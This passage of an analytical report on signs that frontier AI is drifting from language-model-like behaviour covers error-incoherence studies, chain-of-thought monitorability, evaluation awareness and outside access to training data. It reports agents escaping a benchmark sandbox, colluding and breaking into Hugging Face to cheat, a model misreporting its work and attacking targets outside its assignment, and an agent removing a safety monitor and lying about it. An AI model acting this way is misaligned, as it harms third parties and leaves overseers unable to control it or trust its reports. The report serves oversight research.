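Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures instead of preferences. An AI with a wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, while an erratic one should go wrong differently. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1, its mistakes have no common direction.

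Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more scattered, or incoherent, its errors became. Hard questions take more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had clearly higher error incoherence than shorter ones, with almost the same accuracy.

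Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

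Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of more capable AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They caution that their measure requires a known right answer, so it covers open-ended or hidden goals poorly. They also worry that consistent error will dominate as models improve if the training objective itself differs from what the developer intended.

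### Why the two results seem to disagree

Larger models look more coherent in *Utility Engineering* and often less coherent in *The Hot Mess of AI*, but the two measures can give opposite verdicts on identical behavior. Suppose a model answers a question with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. A preference test would record a preference for A, which fits a ranking perfectly well. To calculate error-incoherence, score A as 1 and B as 0, so that the average answer is 0.8:

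| | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the right answer | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| B is the right answer | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |

The model behaves identically in both rows. With two options, error-incoherence equals the share of right answers, so a model that gets more accurate on the question also gets more "incoherent". Hägele and colleagues used more options and a different error formula for their multiple-choice questions. But they scored software repair by whether the code passed each of a set of checks, and the same arithmetic applies to each check.

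Preference tests average over repeated answers and treat the remaining variation as noise, but error-incoherence measures that variation. The preference tests also mostly ask for a single letter, while the most erratic behavior in *The Hot Mess of AI* came after long reasoning. A model could have stable preferences and still carry out long tasks erratically, so both papers could be right.

Neither program measures whether a system's goals stay consistent across situations. A questionnaire is only one situation, and errors on a task with a right answer depend on skill as well as goals. A chess player who always tries to win but blunders differently in every game would have a stable goal but score high on error-incoherence.

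### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, when some of them left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model and described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for benchmark answers.

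METR published the fuller account in August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Greenblatt helped to write. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the program that scored the benchmark, and 89 showed interest in finding solutions. The main motive of about 60 was to understand the scorer.

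The agents did most of this to get the task's reward. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, so many agents could pass only by cheating. Within hours they had answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly assumed that it would also check their records and disqualify cheats, so most of what they did next was an attempt to get around a check that didn't exist.

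The agents' generosity is harder to explain by reward. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, and one agreed to end its run early although it had a large budget left. METR saw little trading of favors and no free-riding. But many of the volunteers thought they were already disqualified and had little to lose, which makes their sacrifice less remarkable. A researcher also told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, so the habit may come from reward.

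Much of the agents' behavior in the incident also looked like that of people in a group. The agents were excited to find one another, wrote of their "peers", and asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", a term from video games. One justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". On the persona account, a model placed among hackers may go on to act as one of them. This account is also consistent with the exceptions, such as an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. But a model trained on human writing would probably describe any plan in human terms, so the tone is weak evidence about what drove the actions.

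The agents showed little sign of a stable goal. Of the 100 agents, 66 were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, which would be useful for almost any goal but were also useful for passing the benchmark. The agents had a common goal because OpenAI had given them tasks from the same benchmark. METR found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and it describes no goal that outlasted the test.

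In the attack, hundreds of agents went wrong in the same direction for days, so it doesn't look like an industrial accident either. It fits Hägele and colleagues' caveat about objectives the developer didn't intend. The agents also checked and repeated one another's work, a kind of error correction that the researchers had expected to make behavior more consistent.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

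In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. It also showed less of what OpenAI calls laziness, which is stopping before a task is complete (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). OpenAI did not yet know what had caused the change for the worse.

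More persistence combined with less restraint suggests that the behavior came from rewards in training. If training rewards finished tasks, a model may lose reward by stopping to ask for permission, and it can earn reward with a false report when the grader can't check the work. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether training worked this way. The model could also have been playing an overeager employee, in which case stricter instructions should have restrained it.

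Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra suggest that instructions have a limited effect on its behavior. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the model through simulated cybersecurity work. It completed attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it did so after the testers had told it that anything not on their list was off limits, and sometimes it reasoned that the action was harmless. This is some evidence against the view that the model is playing a role that a prompt can easily change. However, the institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a simulation than when it believes the targets are real.

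No published account of GPT-6.1 Astra mentions a goal that the model carried from one task to another. A model can overstep its limits to finish an assigned task even if it has no goal beyond that task.

### Observations that would separate the readings

All three readings predict similar behavior in a single incident, so investigators would have to rerun the same model in a different situation to tell them apart.

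| Change to the situation | If the model pursues the task's reward | If it plays a role | If it has a stable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that its score is final and that nothing it does can change it | It stops | It goes on if the character would | It goes on |
| The other agents are gone, and the prompt suggests a different character | It cheats as before | Its behavior changes with the character | It works toward the same end alone |
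| The model gets unrelated work that offers a chance to pursue the suspected aim | It pursues the score of the new task | It does what the new role suggests | The old aim returns, even at the expense of the new task |

The last row is the most informative because only a stable goal predicts that a model will sacrifice its new task for an old aim. A model that chased the score in every task and role, even after users asked it not to, would not fit neatly into either column. Reward would be its stable goal, so its behavior would count as a departure.

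### What incident reports can and cannot show

The attack on Hugging Face shows that it is possible for current agents to organize a joint effort over several days without any person asking for it.

Incident reports don't show how often agents behave this way. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that METR counted, 58% joined the attack, but METR counted only agents that had taken part in the unauthorized exchange of messages. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, the share would be 3.5%. Nobody knows how many of the others would have joined if they had found the messages. According to The Decoder, METR has also collected 44 cases in which agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or fabricated results, but there is no matching count of runs without such problems. Incidents that nobody noticed are missing too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)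 describes several signs that OpenAI overlooked or failed to act on before the attack. The AI Security Institute's percentages do measure how often the behavior occurs, but only in its own simulations.

Incident reports also give weak evidence about causes. METR inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning, and there was so much text that it left most of the sorting to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and that nobody carefully checked the classification of the 100 agents. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained. For the worst incidents, METR wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, which would let them make the comparisons in the table above and check whether training had rewarded the behavior.

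## Observations of how models write out and represent their reasoning

METR inferred the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face from reasoning the agents had written in English. If later models stopped reasoning in text that people can follow, investigators would lose most of this evidence, and those models would lack the fourth property of language models.

### Why the reasoning is readable

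*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, explains why a transformer must write out some of its reasoning on hard enough problems. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information inside the network flows only from earlier layers to later ones. If a calculation needs more steps than the stack can perform, the model has to write an intermediate result as text and then read it back in at the first layer.

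A model that has to write out its reasoning could still give its words private meanings that people would not understand. Korbak and colleagues think pretraining prevents this, because a model that has learned to predict human text tends to use words as people do. A transformer trained only on reward would still have to write things down, but it would have no reason to use English. In a 2018 experiment with much simpler networks, agents that started with random weights and learned only from reward invented their own code of abstract symbols.

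Models also write out reasoning they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit a less reliable basis for monitoring, since further training could change it.

### What could erode it

Reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards only results puts no direct pressure on the text before the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyze this case mathematically. They define a model's language drift as its distance from human writing:

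drift = average over prompts *x* of KL(*P*(· | *x*) ‖ *π*(· | *x*))

*P* is the probability of each combination of reasoning and answer in human writing, and *π* is the model's probability for it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two agree and grows as the model gives less probability to things people would write. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on worked examples keeps drift below a fixed limit, while rewarding only outcomes sets no limit. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

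The definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so the last theorem doesn't prove that better models must become unreadable. Suppose people get a question wrong 10% of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning but gets it wrong only 0.1% of the time. Its drift is 0.37 from the answers alone, and would be 1.06 at an error rate of one in a million. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people can't solve, human-like reasoning followed by a correct answer would mean that the words had changed their meaning. But a model could also write a correct argument in plain English that no person had thought of, which would count as drift and still be readable.

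In their experiments, when the base model could not already do a task, RL caused more drift than training on examples did, and separate runs from the same model and data developed different odd wordings. In one example, a small model trained on school mathematics referred to the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog. If the pattern holds at larger scales, strange wording should be most common where RL teaches skills the model did not learn in pretraining.

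Penalizing long reasoning could also make it less readable. Meta's penalty led Muse Spark to solve some problems with far fewer tokens, and Korbak and colleagues warn that such penalties may make a model skip steps a reader would need.

A model that can do more steps within a single pass through its layers has less need to write out its reasoning. Designs that reason in internal states instead of text would reduce that need the most. Fortune reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, and the experts it interviewed mostly feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique.

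### Measurements from 2025 and early 2026

DeepSeek found that R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A penalty for mixing made the text easier to read but lowered performance. Bilingual people mix languages too, so the mixing was only weak evidence of a private code. While evaluating GPT-5, METR found a stranger sample of reasoning, with fragments such as "Ear illusions" just before an ordinary remark about the final code.

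Sullivan and Koller also describe a 2025 study by Jose, which found unreadable passages in the reasoning of several frontier models. Removing the passages considerably lowered performance, so the models were making some use of them. That alone does not show that the passages had a private meaning, because removing a readable step can also lower performance.

Readable text can also leave out what determined the answer. Researchers test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question and, when the model switches to the hinted answer, checking whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study of models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 found faithfulness as low as 25% for some kinds of hint.

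Researchers disagree about what such figures mean. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a simple search for the hint can count mentions of a hint that had no influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, which would leave no single step to report. Korbak and colleagues note that these tests mostly use simple questions, where the model may not need written reasoning at all. Low faithfulness is also weak evidence that a model is departing from language-model-like behavior. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although it covered only one type of hint.

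*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) examines models' reasoning on difficult problems they had solved. Another model graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether a person could follow the text, and on coverage, which is whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 97% and 100% of the maximum on legibility and between 95% and 99% on coverage. No chain of thought scored below 2 on legibility.

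These scores are compatible with the odd passages in GPT-5, which was not among the five models. They cover only correct answers to exam-like questions, so they may not reflect what happens in long agentic tasks.

### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another model, can tell what a model did from what the monitor can see. In the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did a task and a monitor answered a question about it, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The score combines the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor catches and the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. If the two are multiplied, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags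 everything scores 0.

When nothing pushed the model to hide anything, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which were more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more. It remained in two kinds of test because a change made by the testers had shifted Astra's answers, while the written reasoning justified those answers on grounds that seemed unrelated to the change.

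OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without any written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

This is the best evidence so far that a frontier system is losing part of the fourth property. Most of what Astra writes is still readable, but it writes down less of its reasoning. One ordinary explanation is that a stronger base model can do in a single pass what a weaker one had to write out. In that case, progress in pretraining, the most language-model-like part of training, would weaken another property of language models.

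RL may also have contributed. OpenAI reports that Astra's ability to control the content of its chain of thought increased especially during RL, unlike in previous models. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not significantly rewarded or penalized the reasoning text directly, and was still looking for the cause.

### A shared workspace inside the model

If models write less, researchers will need to look for reasoning inside the network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the network's state at one layer affects what it goes on to write:

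*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the state at layer *l* and token *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the last layer's state at the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a state by *J*ₗ and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

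Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. A lens that links the model's internal patterns to words showed "Soccer" before the model answered. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "Rugby", the model said rugby. They then split the internal representations of many concepts into a part built from these word-linked patterns and a remainder. The word-linked part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

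The model also uses these patterns to reason without writing out the steps. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it represents "spider" internally without writing the word, and if researchers replace that pattern with the one for "ant", it answers 6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers deleted the most active of these patterns throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns a workspace because many parts of the network write to and read from them. The workspace already exists in the pretrained model.

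Today's models therefore do some reasoning without writing it out, but that reasoning seems to rely on concepts that have words. This reliance would be weakening if a later model could still reason in multiple steps after researchers deleted the word-linked patterns, or if swapping the remaining patterns began to change its answers as often as swapping the word-linked ones. The model's unwritten reasoning would then use representations that don't readily translate into words, and neither the chain of thought nor the lens would show it.

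Such a result could also be an artifact of the tool. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and a more capable model may rely more on concepts that take a phrase to express. Researchers would have to refit the lens to each model and repeat the test with a version that handles phrases. The main results so far come from a few Claude models, too few to show a trend.

### When models suspect a test

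Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. It weakens every behavioral indicator, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look better than it is. Anthropic demonstrated this with Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model could blackmail someone. The model never did, but its workspace contained the words "fake" and "fictional". After researchers switched off such patterns, it threatened blackmail in some runs.

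In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. The choice of model that produced the real-use transcripts explained 11% of the variation in ratings, so using transcripts from other models could change the ranking of the judges.

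Other researchers count how often models say in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate in Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such mentions to be rare in six open models.

| Model | Setting | Share of outputs that mention a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 2.8% |
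| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's deception and sabotage tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at the same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| Six open models | Prompts from an honesty test | At most 6.1%, counting weak signs |

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because the model often mentioned being tested. In its simulated coding work, OpenAI tried to correct for test awareness by excluding tasks where either model mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehavior. That correction misses any awareness a model doesn't write down. If models write less, the rates in the table could fall while awareness stays the same or grows.

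### Tracking legibility as a number

Korbak and colleagues urged developers to publish monitorability scores with each model. A useful series would need to separate text that has become unreadable from text that has become unnecessary. Researchers could measure a model's accuracy on the same hard problems under three conditions: without written reasoning (*N*), with its own reasoning (*O*), and with its reasoning rewritten in plain English before it answers (*R*). The gain from writing is *O* − *N*, and the readable share of that gain is (*R* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*). Three made-up models show how the two numbers differ:

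| | *N* | *O* | *R* | Gain from writing | Readable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 20% | 80% | 77% | 60 points | 95% |
| Successor that needs less text | 60% | 90% | 88.5% | 30 points | 95% |
| Successor with a private code | 20% | 80% | 50% | 60 points | 50% |

A falling gain would match what OpenAI describes in Astra, while a falling readable share would be much stronger evidence of a departure.

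A rewriter that fixes mistakes would make the reasoning look more readable than it is, and one that drops details would make it look less readable. Researchers could estimate the error from dropped details by rewriting text that was already plain. They should also use the same rewriter for every model, because a newer one might learn to decode odd wording that people can't follow.

If the problem set is too easy, *O* and *N* will be almost equal and the readable share will be mostly noise. Researchers should compare models both at the same effort setting and at the same length of reasoning, since Astra's deficit was largest at medium effort and shrank at longer lengths. They should also report the worst cases, because an average can hide a few unreadable passages at the hardest steps.

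Neither number measures whether the text is honest or complete. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can look coherent and still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. If developers trained models to raise the score, the series would lose most of its value, because the text could become easier to read without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

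## What outsiders can see of frontier training

Researchers need the full text of a model's reasoning to track how much of it is readable, but developers of closed models mostly show users only a summary. The other indicators have similar problems because a developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own training. An outside evaluator may see part of that evidence for a few weeks or months, and everyone else depends on what the developer publishes.

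### Who can observe each indicator

| Indicator | The developer | An evaluator with access | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Every run, with the forecast made beforehand | METR saw pretraining data at Anthropic | 13 OpenAI models and one Microsoft model |
| Compute mix | Exact figures | METR saw training compute by area at Anthropic | Rough estimates and a few company statements |
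| RL curves | Every run | METR saw RL data at Anthropic and will sample one OpenAI run | Meta's chart for Muse Spark, and research models |
| Benchmark scores | All models, including unreleased ones | Some unreleased models | Released models |
| Coherence tests | Any model at any stage of training | Selected stages of selected models | Finished, released models |
| Reasoning text | All of it | Transluce will see it for a handful of OpenAI models | Open models, and mostly summaries for closed ones |
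| Incidents | Those that it notices | Selected records | Those that someone discloses |

The early indicators are the hardest for outsiders to see. Frontier developers usually treat their loss figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and no other laboratory's figures were available when OpenAI published its own. Microsoft has since published figures for one model. The compute mix and RL curves of closed models are even harder to find, because no developer has published a comparable series for them.

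Anyone can run benchmarks on a released model, but the results are becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's tests of public models suggest the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Outsiders also see only the models that companies decide to sell.

Outsiders can run coherence tests on a finished model in as many situations as they like, but these tests don't show how its goals changed during training. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, was able to track such changes by working with OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that as RL progresses, models can increasingly favor what the grader rewards over what users ask for, or over what OpenAI's leadership says it prefers.

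Incidents become public only if someone notices and reports them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure is an allegation and depends on what the state counts as an incident. If it is anywhere near right, the public knows the details of only a small fraction of these incidents.

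Disclosure also varies between companies. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply. He relies on data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI, because Anthropic has not released anything as detailed. Outsiders therefore can't check whether his conclusion also holds for Anthropic.

### The cost of a nine-month delay

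Cotra and colleagues date the bend in OpenAI's loss to February 2026, and the public learned of it about nine months later, on 22 November. At the new pace of 0.156 a year, the loss would have fallen by about 0.12 in that time, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old pace. Researchers who planned in the summer of 2026 on the assumption that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were relying on badly outdated information.

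Secrecy caused only part of this delay. OpenAI's own staff could not have been sure in February that the pace had changed without seeing at least one or two more models.

In another respect the true delay was longer than nine months, because the trend uses release dates and a developer knows a base model's loss well before release. Outsiders estimate that the largest pretraining runs take three to four months, and RL and safety testing follow. For the first model after the bend, OpenAI may have measured the loss in late 2025, nearly a year before anyone else saw the figure.

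The LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks, in *gw's Shortform*, that public information already explained most of the jump. OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model code-named Spud, later GPT-5.5, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used its spare compute for several larger runs in quick succession. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

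The explanation is plausible, but gw put it together after OpenAI had published the figures. Brockman's remark could have led outsiders to expect a better base model, but they could not have worked out from it how much the loss would fall.

The bend is only weak evidence of a departure from language-model-like behavior, so the delay probably did little harm to anyone watching for one. But a more worrying sign, such as a series of large runs whose results didn't match forecasts, could stay hidden for just as long.

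### Estimating compute from money and chips

Outside estimates of training compute work best for companies that publish their models or file documents for a stock market listing. Denain and Wu say the main constraint on this work is a lack of reliable spending data.

Even good spending data leave a wide range of estimates for training compute. Suppose a company reports spending $10 billion on research compute in a year. In Denain and Wu's three cases, final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of such spending. They assume that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 and that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of the chip's peak speed. Using their figure for the speed of Nvidia's H800 chip, the final runs would have taken between 1.7 × 10^26 and 1.9 × 10^27 operations. The high estimate is about 11 times the low one, although the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.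 The calculation also covers all the year's final runs together, so we can't use it to tell how the company divided any one model's compute between pretraining and RL.

Filings also arrive late. MiniMax listed its shares in January 2026, and its documents covered compute spending from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025.

Outsiders can now rarely estimate compute for closed frontier models. By October 2026, Epoch AI had no compute estimate for any closed frontier model released that year. In March, Denain and Wu hoped that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide better data. Anthropic has since gone public, but a listing also restricts what a company can say. Zvi points out that Anthropic is in a legally required quiet period until 14 December. If the company publishes a new figure, investors could also ask why it was missing from the listing documents.

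### Guessing which models share a base model

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a developer has trained a new base model by testing what the model knows about recent events. They ask it when various public figures died and plot its accuracy by month of death. Accuracy falls as the dates approach the end of the training data, and two models with very similar curves probably share a base model. Analysts also look at the developer's stated knowledge cutoff and at the price, since larger models cost more to run.

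In 2026 such tests suggested that OpenAI's main models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, released over about a year and a half, all shared one base model, and that GPT-5.2 used a different one. GPT-5.5 had a later cutoff and cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, so nearly everyone assumed it was built on a new and larger base model. These guesses are consistent with the flat loss curve that OpenAI later published for the period before 2026.

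Analysts who compared knowledge cutoffs seem to have missed the start of a new trend in pretraining. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 had the same stated cutoff, August 2025, so some analysts were almost certain that they had the same base model, and from outside the change looked like a little more RL. But OpenAI's figures show pretraining improving again from GPT-5.3 onward, as Zvi reads them. OpenAI may have continued training the old base model on more text, which would lower the loss without changing the cutoff.

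A later knowledge cutoff doesn't always mean a new base model, because midtraining on recent text can give an old one new knowledge. The cutoff is also hard to pin down, because there is less text about recent deaths than about older ones, so accuracy on questions about them fades gradually. A model may also have learned a fact and fail to use it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave answers that denied the year could be 2026 and treated later events as fiction. Even a correct guess shows only that there is a new base model and gives no information about its loss.

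Outsiders make similar inferences from redacted documents. METR's chart of Anthropic's progress includes several unreleased models under code names. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of them had the same dates as public models and inferred that they were other versions of the same pretrained models. The unreleased versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay then found that a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fitted the chart quite well. This is a reasonable alternative to METR's reading, but it depends on guesses that only Anthropic could confirm.

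### What developers must disclose

Most of what developers publish about training is voluntary, and they have been publishing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies revealed least about.

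The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose more about training than the American state laws do. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training methods and the compute they used, and give these documents to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act does not list loss among the required items. The public gets only a summary of the training data, so only regulators can use the compute figures.

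California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and RL, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving compute from pretraining to RL. But developers do not have to publish the total or how they divided it. The largest ones must publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

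New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, but it doesn't require developers to publish loss or the compute mix either. The state laws therefore mainly help outsiders learn about incidents, which are a late sign.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside an AI company for weeks or months and can see much of what its employees see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons for the arrangement. Evaluators used to test the final version of a model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development. Some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Tests of a finished model are also less reliable because models can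 sometimes tell they are being tested.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 that the company would bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations and said the agreements would also support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary AI safety agreement.

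| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
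| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about internal-only models |

The terms fall short of the pledge. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

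Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots as a first step but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He also quotes three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, who think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

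These criticisms are fair, but the pilots will give outsiders far more time than before. METR spent only six days on site when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR will also set its own priorities within the RL run, and can look at saved versions of the model, its rollouts and the records of OpenAI's monitors. Researchers would need this kind of evidence to see whether a model's goals become more stable as RL continues. Apollo's question about detection overlaps with the fourth property, reasoning in human language. The announced scopes do not include pretraining loss or the compute mix.

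METR had asked for more in October, when it proposed a broad survey of misalignment at a developer. Ideally, its researchers would have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also wanted to analyze internal incidents. Ajeya Cotra hopes that other companies will publish their loss figures. To help outsiders spot a departure from language-model-like behavior, companies would also have to publish the compute and the forecast behind each run, and ideally the date pretraining ended.

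At Anthropic, METR saw much more of the early evidence. Its investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's pledge. According to METR's report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, Anthropic shared data on pretraining and RL, training compute by area, benchmark results for internal models and forecasts for future ones. This covers nearly every early indicator in the first table. METR warned that Anthropic's redactions would make the public rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

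By early December 2026, OpenAI had published its loss record and was giving evaluators access under narrow terms, while Anthropic had shown one evaluator a great deal but published little of it. Amodei had also written a second essay on pacing AI development, which set out what he wants from legislation and the steps Anthropic had taken on its own, as Zvi noted. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will run into 2027, and Transluce's six weeks will end in January at the earliest, so the main findings are unlikely to appear before 2027.

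### The case against disclosure

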